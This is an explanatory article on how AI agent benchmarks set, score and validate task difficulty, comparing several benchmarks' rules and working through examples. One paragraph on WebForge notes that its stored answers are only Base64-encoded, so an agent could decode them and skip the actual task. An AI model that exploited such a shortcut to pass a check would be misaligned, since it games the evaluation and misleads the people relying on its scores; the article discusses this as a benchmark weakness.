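# How AI agent benchmarks set and measure task difficulty

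## What does it mean to say that an agent task is difficult?

A computer-use agent is a program that operates software through the same interface a person would use. A language model inside the program receives a description of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and then receives the updated screen. A web agent does the same within a browser. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way to check the outcome. Many benchmarks also include a difficulty rating for each task. The rating can be based on the designer's plan, the properties of the finished page or a record of agents' failures, and these can produce different ratings for the same task.

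### A small task and its check

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,910 short tasks on ordinary web controls, includes a task on a page with three similar tables, labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. Within 20 steps, the agent has to filter the Invoices table to show the payment status "Late" and the currency "EUR", then click the button that applies the filters. The agent succeeds only if a short program confirms that the Invoices table shows both filters, that the agent applied them with that table's own button, and that the other two tables remain unfiltered.

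*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on business software, defines the general form of such a task. It has sets of possible states, actions and observations, a transition function that gives the next state after each action, and a reward function that determines whether the final state counts as success. In the Invoices task, the states are the possible settings of the three tables, and the checking program is the reward function. An agent's observation mode is the form in which it sees and acts on the page. In one ComponentBench mode, the agent receives a screenshot and a text tree of the page's elements, and it names the element it wants to click. In another, it receives only the screenshot and must give coordinates.

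The success rate is the share of attempts that pass the check, so it depends on what the check requires. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on 47 simulated cases in which the agent arranges care for a patient, using text tools instead of a screen. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but only 52.5% of all its runs passed the benchmark's full check, which also fails a run if the agent acted without permission, without evidence or against a prohibition.

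### Why benchmarks label difficulty

An overall success rate can hide large differences between models at the same level of difficulty. In BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each passed 74 of 141 runs, or 52.5%. Vasudevan and colleagues also sort their cases into light, standard and hard, and the two models differ on the first two levels. Grok 4.6 passed 92.6% of its runs on light cases and 64.4% on standard ones, while Claude Opus 5 passed 74.1% and 75.6%. Both passed 29.0% on hard cases. The difference on light cases would matter to someone who needed an agent for routine work, although there are only nine such cases and the gap is five runs out of 27.

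Difficulty labels can also help identify which ability an agent lacks. A single overall level is too coarse for this, so a benchmark needs difficulty dimensions, each of which is one aspect of a task that is meant to make it harder. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a browser benchmark, grades every task on seven dimensions and compares accuracy at the easiest and hardest levels of each. From the easiest to the hardest level of visual complexity, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy fell by 35.0 percentage points and the weaker Gemini-3-Flash's by 36.3. On reasoning and calculation, the drops were 33.1 and 42.2 points. This suggests that the weaker model falls further behind when tasks require harder reasoning than when they are more visually complex. The inference is tentative because WebForge tasks that are hard on one dimension tend to be hard on others too.

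Builders also have to care about difficulty because a task can't help rank models if they all pass it or all fail it, and hard tasks become easy as models improve. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier set of mostly short desktop tasks. The new benchmark's 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the older ones. The same model completed 20.6% of them and scored 54.8% when partial progress counted. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's newest model, listed partial-credit scores between 79.5% and 89.3% for five models on a portion of the successor version, OSWorld 2.1. These scores are not directly comparable with the 20.6%, because partial credit is more lenient than completion and the task set is not identical,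 but they show that a hard benchmark can lose much of its room for improvement within months.

Guan and colleagues responded to the same problem by using their first round of results to find the kinds of control that agents still mishandled. They then generated 912 new, hard tasks on only those kinds. Gemini 3 Flash, working from screenshots alone, scored 85.4% on the full set and 60.9% on the new one.

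### Planned, realised and observed difficulty

Before the page for the Invoices task existed, a language model wrote the task's specification and rated the task hard, the third of four difficulty tiers. It also scored the task 4 out of 5 for disambiguation, because the agent would have to tell three similar tables apart. This is the task's planned difficulty, the difficulty its designer meant it to have. Guan and colleagues call it "intended difficulty".

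A second model then wrote the code for the page, which can unintentionally change the difficulty. If the Invoices table had a large heading and wide margins, for example, finding the right table would be easier than a score of 4 suggests. Cramped filter menus would make the task harder. Realised difficulty is the structural difficulty of the task as it was built. To measure it in ComponentBench, a person carried out each task twice, and the shorter recording became the reference path, a sequence of actions that solves the task. A program replays this path in a browser and extracts 24 structural features, which are properties of the task that can be measured without running an agent. They include the size of the smallest target, the number of options on offer and the depth of menus that open on top of the page. A snapshot of the starting page would not be enough, because a menu's options may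 not exist on the page until someone opens it.

The program averages the features into scores on the same seven dimensions that the specification used, so the page can be compared directly with the plan. However, only sixteen of the features come from the rendered page. The other eight come from general information about the type of control.

Observed difficulty is how often agents or people fail a task, or how long it takes them. To measure it for the Invoices task, one would run several agents and count the failures, or time a person doing it. The failure count is hard to interpret without knowing which agents were run and in which observation mode. Across six models, the average pass rate for tasks in the same planned tier as the Invoices task was 77.4% with the text tree and 57.6% with screenshots alone.

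The observed difficulty of a single task is also unstable. When Guan and colleagues repeated their runs on 278 tasks, overall success rates changed by at most 1.4 points, but individual borderline tasks flipped between pass and fail. Estimating difficulty reliably requires many results per task or a statistical model such as the Rasch model, which estimates task difficulty and agent ability together from passes and failures.

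A task's planned difficulty, the difficulty of the finished page, and the agents' failure rate might not match. The plan might rate the Invoices task as hard because the tables look alike, but the finished page might make them easy to tell apart, and agents might still fail because they don't apply the filters. A high failure rate would seem to confirm the plan's rating, although the failures had nothing to do with the reason for it. In ComponentBench, an automatic analysis attributed 11.6% of 8,864 failed runs to a missing confirmation, such as not applying filters.

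### When the value is fixed and where it comes from

Yuan and colleagues present WebForge as the first benchmark of its kind with a priori control over seven dimensions, meaning that the levels are chosen before the task is generated. They contrast it with EntWorld, whose difficulty score is post-hoc, meaning that it is computed or assigned once the task exists. EntWorld's score is post-hoc only in its timing and doesn't depend on how agents perform. It is a weighted sum of features of the database query behind each task, so Mo and colleagues can compute it without running an agent. Vasudevan and colleagues likewise compute BABA-Bench's difficulty bands from the structure of each finished case, such as the number of parties that the agent cannot contact on the first day, without using model results.

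Other post-hoc values come from nothing except results. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computing infrastructure, breaks most of its tasks into separate checks and gives each check the weight

w = (1 − p) + 0.1,

where p is the share of recorded attempts that passed it. A check that nine attempts in ten pass has a weight of 0.2, and a check that no attempt passes has a weight of 1.1. An agent's score on a task is the weight of the checks it passed divided by the total weight. In one example, an agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest scores about 0.53, where equal weights would give it 0.875. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates computer-use tasks, takes a simpler route: several different agents attempt each new task, and their success rates serve as its "empirical difficulty".

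Difficulty values fixed in advance can also be based on either a task's structure or agents' results. WebForge's levels describe the task's planned structure, such as the number of page changes between start and finish. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses the agent's results on the current task to set the difficulty of the next one before any agent has attempted it. If the agent's success rate is above 70%, the generator must write a new and significantly harder task. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for simulated agents that must reason about what other agents know, also uses earlier results. Its generator starts from example tasks drawn from the existing pool, with a chosen ratio of tasks that agents failed.

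Timing and source are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur.

| | From the task's structure | From agents' results |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the task exists** | Yuan and colleagues: levels on seven dimensions | *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*: a harder task once success on the current one passes 70% |
| **After the task exists** | Mo and colleagues: weighted sum of query features | *InfraBench*: weight of each check from its pass rate |

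The Invoices task provides examples for three of the four cells. Its planned difficulty belongs in the upper left, its realised difficulty in the lower left and its observed difficulty in the lower right. It would also provide an example for the upper right if agents solved nearly every page with three tables and the generator therefore had to write a page with six.

Some procedures measure a task's difficulty between drafts and use the result to revise it. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), a designer model proposes a task and a separate solver attempts it. The designer revises the task if it is too easy (the solver succeeds on the first attempt) or too hard (the solver never succeeds).

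Setting difficulty a priori lets a benchmark builder request a hundred tasks at a given level, whereas a post-hoc score can only sort existing tasks. A label based on a task's structure is a prediction about how agents will perform, so results can contradict it. Claude Opus 5, for example, did slightly better on BABA-Bench's standard cases than on its supposedly easier light ones. In InfraBench, a check has a high weight because attempts failed it, so the weight can't be wrong about those attempts in the same way, but it also can't explain why they failed.

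The same formula can fall in different rows of the table depending on how it is used. EntWorld applies its score post hoc, but a generator could use the same features and weights for a priori control by aiming for a chosen score. Some features, such as the number of tables to join and whether to include a subquery, are chosen while writing the query, so the generator could fix those first and write the question around them. Others, such as the number of rows the query returns, are known only after the query has run, so the generator would have to try several queries and discard the ones that missed the target.

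Some task generators already use counts of this kind. *Anchor* (2026) describes one for business-software tasks, with parameters that control each task's scale and structure. Across 300 generated tasks, agents' pass rates tended to be lower when a task had more manufacturing orders, purchase orders and distinct vendors.

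## How is difficulty scored after a task is written?

A task's builder can score its difficulty by counting things in it, such as steps, by asking people to rate it, or by combining counts and ratings into one number. The simplest rule in use is a step count with two cut-offs, and the most elaborate is a weighted sum of five factors. Nearly all these scoring rules include a threshold or weight that someone had to choose.

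### Counting the steps

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, in *An Illusion of Progress?*. Once a task was written, they scored its difficulty by counting the steps in a human annotator's reference path. Tasks of up to 5 steps are easy (83 tasks), those of 6 to 10 are medium (143), and those of 11 or more are hard (74).

Xue and colleagues also ran a deliberately simple agent on 100 of the tasks. It writes one Google query, opens a result and looks there for the answer, without doing anything else on the site. It solved nearly 50% of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. This order matches the labels, but an agent that never navigates a website could hardly have produced any other. The result mainly shows that a search engine offers few shortcuts through the long tasks, and is weaker evidence that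 those tasks are hard for an agent that can navigate.

A task's step count also depends on the website and when the steps are counted. The same purchase might take four clicks in one shop and nine in another, and a redesign can change either number. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. They say they will replace tasks that stop working with new ones of similar difficulty, which is one practical use for a difficulty label.

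### Rating what the agent has to see

Under this rule, two three-step tasks get the same label even if one requires reading small print in a photograph. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) had already rated action and visual difficulty separately. Its 910 tasks run on three self-hosted websites, and all require some visual understanding. Action difficulty is based on the estimated number of actions a person would need: up to 3 is easy, 4 to 9 is medium, and 10 or more is hard. Visual difficulty also has three levels. The overall level is the average of the two, although human judgement may depart from it.

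Averaging can give the same label to tasks that are difficult for different reasons. A task with three actions and hard images is rated medium, and so is a task with twelve actions and easy images. An agent with poor vision would probably fail the first and might pass the second.

VisualWebArena's cut-offs also differ from those of Online-Mind2Web. A task of four or five steps is medium on VisualWebArena's action scale but easy on Online-Mind2Web, and a task of ten steps is hard on the first but medium on the second. Readers therefore can't compare "medium" tasks across benchmarks without looking up each benchmark's rule. VisualWebArena's labels date from when the best agent passed 16.4% of the tasks and people passed 88.7%.

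### Skill levels that change the final score

In both of these benchmarks, the label only sorts the tasks. Davydova, Jeffries and colleagues (2025), in *OSUniverse*, also use it to decide how much each task counts. OSUniverse has 160 desktop tasks on five levels, which the builders define by the skills that an agent needs. An agent's score is

Score = 100% × Σ (tasks passed at the level × weight) / Σ (tasks at the level × weight),

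where both sums run over the five levels. The weight doubles from each level to the next. The last column below gives the passes of the best agent that Davydova and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Computer Use Agent, worked out from its success rates.

| Level | What the tasks involve | Weight | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Reading the screen and answering | 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Wood | Short tasks with everything in view | 1 | 58 | 50 |
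| Bronze | Longer tasks with scrolling, dialog windows or calendars | 2 | 48 | 36 |
| Silver | Several subtasks, often in several applications | 4 | 32 | 11 |
| Gold | Long open-ended tasks, drawing with the mouse, real-time games | 8 | 11 | 1 |

The agent passed 109 of the 160 tasks, or 68.1%. Its weighted score is 179.5 out of 375.5, or 47.8%. The 11 Gold tasks make up 7% of the benchmark but 23% of the available score. Passing one more Gold task would have raised the weighted score as much as passing eight more Wood tasks.

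Davydova and colleagues justify the weights by saying the tasks vary significantly in complexity. That is a reason to give harder tasks more weight, but not a reason to choose doubling rather than some other increase. With weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the same runs would have scored 59.0%.

The levels are based partly on task structure and partly on what agents could do at the time. Davydova and colleagues describe the levels as representing the current state of agents, and they calibrated the tasks so that the best agents of the time would score no more than 50%. They expected those agents to handle Paper and Wood with few problems and to fail most of Gold. The agent's falling success from level to level therefore partly confirms a forecast about the agents of 2025, so it isn't an independent test of a structural rule.

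### Points for conditions and for length

A rule that a program can apply needs properties that it can count. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, use two. Their benchmark has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, and tests whether an agent's answer rests on evidence that the agent saw while browsing. For each task, people wrote a list of evidence checks, which are the facts that an agent must confirm on the site before it can justify an answer. The difficulty level is

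Level = 1 + (1 if N ≥ 4) + (1 if L > 170),

where N is the number of conditions the agent must satisfy and L is the length of the instruction in characters. Nam and colleagues multiply the length of Korean instructions by 2.2, because Korean packs more information into each character.

One English task reads, in part, "My apartment is tiny, but my cousin sometimes sleeps over." The agent has to find a suitable piece of furniture on IKEA's website. The task has three evidence checks, and the whole instruction is 158 characters long, so it gets no extra points and stays at Level 1. Adding "I live in Leeds." would bring the instruction to 175 characters and move the task to Level 2 without changing what the agent has to find.

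There is a better case that the number of conditions matters, but that number depends on how people divide them. Nam and colleagues had two annotators independently write checks for 50 tasks, and a third person judged that the two sets asked for equivalent things in 48 of them. This shows strong agreement about content, but the comparison covered whole sets. One annotator could still write as four checks what another writes as three, which would move the task across the threshold between three and four.

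Agents did worse at higher levels. Nam and colleagues count a run as a grounded success if the agent completes the task, sees all the required evidence and makes no central claim that goes beyond it. The grounded success rate fell from 43.2% at Level 1 to 33.8% at Level 3. Part of this drop would occur even if every check were equally easy, because a run must satisfy all of them. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each check would meet all three in 73% of its runs and all four in 66%. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain task success, which doesn't require the evidence checks, also fell with each level.

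### Weighted ratings by experts

Some properties that make work difficult are hard to count, such as the specialist knowledge it requires. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench*, therefore rely on people's ratings, but they fix the way the ratings combine. Their agents build complete financial spreadsheets from written instructions. Each task gets a rating from 1 to 6 for its scope (S), the difficulty of the modelling (M), the finance knowledge required (F) and the Excel skill required (E). The level is

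Level = S/3 + M/3 + F/6 + E/6, rounded to the nearest whole number,

from 1 (Very Easy) to 6 (Very Hard). A written description accompanies every point on every scale. For finance knowledge, 3 means what someone learns in a business degree, and 5 means an unusual topic that requires work experience in the field.

One example task from Yen and colleagues, First Time Buyer, has a few steps with simple linked calculations and requires basic finance knowledge and nested Excel formulas. That description corresponds to ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 3 on the four scales. The weighted sum is 13/6, or about 2.17, which makes the task Easy and matches the label Yen and colleagues give it.

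The sum is always a multiple of one sixth, so it can fall exactly halfway between two levels, and the task's level then depends on the rounding rule. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, apply the same ratings and weights to 101 new tasks and round halves up, so 3.5 becomes level 4. Only one task scored as Very Hard, and they relabelled it Hard by hand because a level with one task would not be representative.

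The weighting lets low ratings offset a high one. A task rated 6 for Excel and 2 for everything else scores 2.67, which counts as Medium, even though a 6 means that nobody can solve the task without advanced functions.

The scope scale takes account of solving time as well as structure. A rating of 3 requires at least 30 minutes of solving time in a competition, and a rating of 4 at least an hour, so the label already includes observed difficulty for people. Poeltl and colleagues also estimate time separately. They divide each task into steps, estimate how long a modeller with about three years of experience would need for each, and add the results. They had tried having AI make these estimates but found them too unreliable. The longest task is estimated at 33 hours.

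In MBABench, agents score lower on tasks at higher difficulty levels. The best average score was 92.4 out of 100 at level 2 and 72.6 at level 4. The benchmark has few tasks at level 5 and none at level 6, so the top of the scale remains largely untested.

### How EntWorld generates a task

With EntWorld, Mo and colleagues aim to replace subjective ratings with a quantity that a program can compute. This is possible because every EntWorld task starts from a database. The benchmark uses six open-source business systems, including the customer management system EspoCRM and the IT service platform iTOP. Each system stores its records in tables, and a schema defines the tables and their columns.

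The generator first discards empty tables. A language model then reads the names and contents of the remaining tables and describes the business purpose and key fields of each. Next, the generator looks for links between tables. The schema defines some links as foreign keys, which are columns that point to a record in another table. Where there are no foreign keys, the language model guesses links from column names and data types. The generator keeps a guess only if a test query that joins the two tables returns valid results. It then uses the confirmed links to compile a list of workflows, each with its core tables, their relationships and a description of the business activity.

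For each workflow, a language model writes task templates. Each template contains an instruction in English and Chinese, an SQL database query, and placeholders for names or values. The generator fills the placeholders with real records and runs the query to confirm that it returns a result. It then removes duplicate instructions and tasks with invalid answers, and converts the remaining tasks to the format of WebArena, an earlier web benchmark.

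As an invented example, suppose that a customer system has tables for support cases, accounts and users. A template might ask how many open cases belong to the accounts that a certain user manages. With a real name filled in, the query would look like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM cases
JOIN accounts ON cases.account_id = accounts.id
JOIN users ON accounts.manager_id = users.id
WHERE users.name = 'Anna Weber' AND cases.status = 'Open'
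```

The agent never sees this query. It receives the question in words and has to find the answer by clicking through the system's pages.

### The five factors

A module called QuestionDifficultyAnalyzer then gives the task its post-hoc score:

D = Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the task's value on one factor, and each wᵢ is the weight of that factor. Mo and colleagues describe five factors:

- **Table complexity** depends on the number of tables and on the type of template.
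- **Relational complexity** depends on the number of relationships between the tables.
- **Operation complexity** depends on what the query does. Reading records (SELECT) counts as relatively simple. Creating, changing or deleting them (INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE) counts as more complex because of "higher operational risk and execution complexity".
- **Result complexity** depends on the number of rows and columns that the query returns.
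- **SQL complexity** depends on whether the query uses joins, WHERE conditions, subqueries (queries inside the query) and aggregation operators such as counts and sums.

Mo and colleagues call the weights "predefined" but don't give their values. They also don't say how a count becomes a factor value, for example whether a result of 200 rows counts 200 times as much as a result of one row. Code could answer both questions. They announce the release of EntWorld as a testbed in their abstract, but they link to no repository, and no public one appears to exist as of December 2026.

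### Two tasks worked through

The formula can still be tried out with invented counting rules and two invented sets of weights, none of which come from EntWorld. The example below compares the question about Anna Weber's open cases with a request for the name and phone number of every account in Berlin. There are twelve such accounts, and the request reads one table with a single WHERE condition.

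| Factor | Invented counting rule | Open cases | Berlin list | Weights, set A | Weights, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Number of tables | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Relational | Number of links between tables | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Operation | 1 for SELECT, 3 for anything else | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Result | Rows plus columns | 2 | 14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| SQL | Kinds of SQL construct used, out of four | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

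With set A, the scores are

D(open cases) = 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.75 = 2.25

D(Berlin list) = 0.20 + 0 + 0.20 + 1.40 + 0.25 = 2.05

and the question about open cases is slightly harder. Set B moves a tenth of the total weight from SQL complexity to result complexity. The open cases now score 2.15 and the Berlin list 3.35, so the order reverses. Neither set is obviously unreasonable. Someone who thinks that agents struggle to copy long lists would prefer set B, and someone who thinks that they struggle to combine information would prefer set A.

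The counting rule matters as much as the weights. If the result factor were capped at 5, the Berlin list would score 1.15 with set A and 1.55 with set B, and the open cases would be rated harder with either set.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A request for the phone number of one named account would have the values 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1. The question about open cases is at least as high on every factor, so it gets the higher score under any positive weights. The missing weights matter for pairs like the two in the table, where each task is higher on at least one factor. A separate problem is that table, relational and SQL complexity overlap whenever a query joins another table, so it is unclear how much the sum can mean.

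### A factor that is the same for every task

The operation factor is 1 for both tasks in the example, and it can't vary within EntWorld because all 1,756 evaluation tasks only retrieve information. Mo and colleagues state that the tasks are all SELECT operations and leave tasks that write to the database for future work. The generator already has procedures for tasks that change data. It runs the change, checks which rows it affected, reverses it, and marks the task so that the system is reset after each attempt.

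The operation term therefore adds the same amount to every score, whatever its weight, so the ranking depends only on the other four factors. If EntWorld had included a task to close all of Anna Weber's open cases, which is an UPDATE, the operation value in the example would have risen from 1 to 3, adding 0.40 to the score with either set of weights. Without such tasks, D can't reflect the kind of work that Mo and colleagues consider more complex.

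### What the score saves, and what it leaves unchecked

Scores of this kind cost almost nothing to compute, even for 1,756 tasks, because a program can count the tables and joins in each query once it is written. Measuring difficulty by running agents costs far more. Mo and colleagues report an average of $0.16 per task for GPT-4.1, or about $281 for one pass through the benchmark, which yields a single success or failure per task. Poeltl and colleagues spent more than $57,000 on about 2,000 runs of the longer spreadsheet tasks.

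The scores are also repeatable, because the same query on the same database always produces the same counts, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a spreadsheet task deserves a 3 or a 4 for scope. EntWorld packages each system with its data so that the number of rows in a result doesn't change over time. Choosing the weights still requires judgement, but the same weights apply to every task.

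The builder can score a new task immediately, and the score stays the same when better models appear. The builder can therefore balance easy and hard tasks in a benchmark, or between training and test sets, before anyone has run an agent. Mo and colleagues divided their training data partly by "task complexity", though they don't say whether this means D.

Mo and colleagues had the results they needed to test whether D predicts agents' success rates. They report success rates by business system, number of steps and observation mode, but not by D. They could have ranked the tasks by D, divided them into five groups of about 350, and compared the groups' success rates. GPT-4.1 passed 47.61% of the tasks, so there are plenty of successes and failures to compare. With groups of that size, a gap of eight percentage points between the groups with the lowest and highest D would be more than chance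 would usually produce, although the gap would need to be somewhat larger because tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Repeating the comparison for each factor separately would show which of the four that vary deserve any weight.

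## How can difficulty be set before a task is generated?

WebForge sets a task's difficulty before generating it, whereas EntWorld's generator writes a query first and scores it afterwards. Someone requests a domain, such as consumer transactions, and an overall difficulty level from 1 to 3, and four agents based on language models produce a task to match. The Plan Agent writes a blueprint of the task and its website. The Generation Agent builds the website, the Refinement Agent repairs it and adds pop-ups and other distractions, and the Validation Agent tries to carry out the solution in a browser. Yuan and colleagues generated 1,260 tasks, 60 for each combination of seven domains and three levels, and kept 934.

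The blueprint contains a difficulty vector, which is a list of seven levels, one for each difficulty dimension.

### Seven dimensions with three levels each

| Dimension | 1 (easy) | 2 (medium) | 3 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump depth: page changes from start to finish | Fewer than 3 | 3 to 5 | 6 or more |
| Jump breadth: most options to consider on one page | Fewer than 3 | 3 to 5 | 6 or more |
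| Page interaction: actions on one page | Fewer than 3, such as clicks or a single field | 3 to 5, such as a form with several fields | 6 or more, such as a multi-step form |
| Visual complexity: reliance on visual reasoning | The page's text is enough | One simple chart or image | Harder visual work, such as comparing two charts |
| Information complexity: how hard the key facts are to find | Prominent | Moderately dense, so the agent has to scan | Buried in long documents or noise |
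| Reasoning and calculation | Direct lookup | Simple arithmetic, comparison or filtering | Multi-step reasoning, optimisation or complex mathematics |
| Risk factor: actions that the agent can't undo | Low risk | Irreversible, with a clear confirmation step | Irreversible, with no obvious warning |

The first three dimensions are counts, so two people examining the same page should usually agree on the level. The other four are descriptions that require judgement. For example, one person might call totalling a hotel bill with tax simple arithmetic, and another might call it multi-step reasoning. The hardest level is also open-ended, so a task with six page changes and a task with sixty both get a 3 for jump depth.

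### From a vector to an overall level

Three rules connect the vector to the overall level. A Level 1 task has at most two dimensions at 2 and none at 3. A Level 2 task has at least two dimensions at 2 and at most one at 3. A Level 3 task has at least two at 3 and at least two at 2. Yuan and colleagues wanted a high level to require several kinds of difficulty at once instead of extreme difficulty in one dimension.

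Seven dimensions with three possible values each give 3⁷ = 2,187 vectors, so one can check whether the rules assign each vector exactly one level. Level 1, for example, covers 29 vectors: one with no dimension at 2, seven with one dimension at 2, and 21 with two.

| | Dimensions at 2 | Dimensions at 3 | Number of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits Level 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 29 |
| Fits Level 2 | 2 or more | 0 or 1 | 519 |
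| Fits Level 3 | 2 or more | 2 or more | 1,092 |
| Fits both Level 1 and Level 2 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Fits no level | 0 or 1 | 1 or more | 568 |

The rules for the two levels overlap on 21 vectors, those with exactly two dimensions at 2 and the rest at 1. The Plan Agent could produce a task with one of these vectors for either level, so the task's level depends on which one someone requested.

The 568 vectors without a level are about a quarter of the total. They include the vector with every dimension at 3, which fails the Level 3 rule because it has no dimension at 2. The hardest vectors that the rules accept have five dimensions at 3 and two at 2. The exclusion of the all-3 vector is probably an accident of wording. It would qualify if the Level 3 rule required two further dimensions at 2 *or* 3, but 210 other vectors would still have no level, including every vector with one dimension at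 3 and the rest at 1. The rules therefore exclude tasks that are hard only because of their reasoning, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single dimension.

The person who requests a task sets only the domain and the overall level. The Plan Agent then chooses the seven values within the rules, and it uses some levels much more than others. Of the 934 tasks, 621 have page interaction set to 2, and only 13 have risk factor set to 3. Yuan and colleagues say the second number is low because real websites rarely allow irreversible actions without a warning. The framework also lets a user force a dimension to a chosen level, for instance to test safety, but Yuan and colleagues didn't use this option for the benchmark.

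### A wedding venue on paper

Yuan and colleagues describe a Level 3 task in the consumer domain from start to finish. The Plan Agent works in two stages, each with a different model. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a draft at a temperature of 2.0, which makes a model's output more random and so more varied. In the draft, a user wants to book the Grand Estate Gardens for a wedding in May 2026. The agent must find a date that is in one of the cheaper bands of a colour-coded price calendar and also within the white roses' peak bloom, shown on a separate chart. It must then book the venue for 80 guests with premium catering and report the confirmation code and total price.

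Gemini-3-Pro gave the draft the vector (3, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2), in the order of the dimensions table. The second value, for jump breadth, is wrong by WebForge's definitions. The model chose the easiest level on the grounds that "lists are short (3–5 items)", but three to five options is the middle level.

Claude-4.5-Opus then revised the draft at a temperature of 1.0. This second model checks the logic of the plan and its compliance with the level rules, and it has to change at least 30 to 50% of the draft. It added a fourth price band and a service fee of 10% that appears only on the venue's overview page. It also added a preference for a Saturday, which reduced the dates that fully satisfy the user from four to one, 16 May. The correct total became

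$3,200 for the venue + 80 × $90 for catering = $10,400, plus 10% = $11,440.

The revised vector is (3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2). Only jump breadth changed, and Claude-4.5-Opus justified the change by citing the five venues in the search results, the five tabs on the venue's page and the four catering options. Part of this change corrects the earlier mistake. The extra price band, the hidden fee and the Saturday condition made the task harder without changing the vector, because visual complexity and reasoning were already at 3 and information complexity stayed at 2.

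The revised plan has counting problems of its own. It lists eight page transitions, but its route has eight pages and therefore seven transitions. This doesn't change the level, which starts at six. The page interaction count is closer to a boundary. Claude-4.5-Opus counted four interactions on the booking form: date, guests, catering and contact name. The form it designed also has an email field and a continue button. If the button counts, as the definition of the dimension suggests, the page has six interactions and should get a 3. The task would stay at Level 3 either way, but an analysis of page interaction would put it in the wrong group. One example, picked to illustrate the process, can't show how common such errors are.

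### Building the site changes the task

The Generation Agent looked at three real wedding websites for layout and style, then built eight pages with ten images. It drew the price calendar and the bloom chart with Python, so their dates match the plan.

It also made the site return plausible confirmation codes for wrong bookings. If an agent books a valid weekday instead of the Saturday, the code differs from the correct one only in its last digit. Wrong catering, a wrong number of guests and an invalid date each produce another plausible code, so the agent gets no error message that would prompt it to try again. The plan had awarded 75% of the credit for a valid weekday, but the finished site treats that booking as wrong. Neither change affects the difficulty vector, which has no dimension for feedback or for the strictness of the check.

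Yuan and colleagues say they encrypt the correct answers to stop agents from reading them in the site's files, but they use Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. An agent that decoded the answers could skip the charts, the form and the arithmetic, so none of the seven levels would describe the work it had done.

The Refinement Agent next expanded the site from 8 pages to 18. It created blog, login and privacy policy pages for links that had led nowhere. It also added a cookie banner that appears after one second and an advertisement for a private tour that appears after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. An agent being tested on the site now has more pages to get lost in and has to close a window that covers the page.

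Other repairs made the task easier. The first version of the form displayed errors in a type of browser dialog that can block an automated agent completely, so the Refinement Agent moved the messages onto the page. It also made the search show the list of five venues even when the query doesn't match the target venue. An agent that picks the wrong venue reaches a page headed "Content Unavailable" with a button back to the search. Together, the repairs could have made the task harder or easier, and Yuan and colleagues don't describe anyone rating the seven dimensions again afterward.

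### What validation tests

The Validation Agent receives the finished site together with its solution path. It checks whether the reasoning in the path leads to the correct answer, carries out the actions in a browser, and compares the result with the stored answer. A task passes if

final answer = correct answer and number of steps ≤ 50.

The condition includes neither the difficulty vector nor the overall level, so a task planned for Level 3 would pass even if a mistake in the site let an agent finish it in four clicks. Validation shows that the task is solvable, but it relates to difficulty only through the upper limit of 50 steps.

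In the wedding task, the plan's solution has 17 steps, and the Validation Agent needed 24 and about six minutes. The two counts measure slightly different things, because several of the 17 steps are pure thinking, such as finding the dates that the two charts have in common, while one of the 24 can combine several clicks and entries. According to the record of the run, the extra effort went into closing the advertisement, which took one step, and filling in the date field, which took eight, from the twelfth to the nineteenth. The site had turned the agent's first entry into a date in the year 516 and set the rent to $0. The agent tried several date formats, but the price updated only when it clicked on another field after typing.

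No dimension had predicted this. Page interaction is rated by the number of fields in a form and does not measure how awkward they are. The agent handled the two charts quickly, although the plan rated visual complexity and reasoning at the hardest level. Its speed is weak evidence that the charts are easy, because it had already read the solution.

### How filtering can change a level

Each level began with 420 tasks, and validation removed a different share of each.

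| Level | Generated | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 301 | 71.7% |
| 2 | 420 | 340 | 81.0% |
| 3 | 420 | 293 | 69.8% |

Some tasks must fail validation for reasons other than difficulty. Level 1 is the easiest level, yet its pass rate is nine points below Level 2's, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Yuan and colleagues list faults such as broken buttons and wrong stored answers. The quality of the plan also affects the pass rate. On a sample of 210 tasks, 59.5% passed when they left out the second planning stage, and 51.4% passed when they also left out the Refinement Agent.

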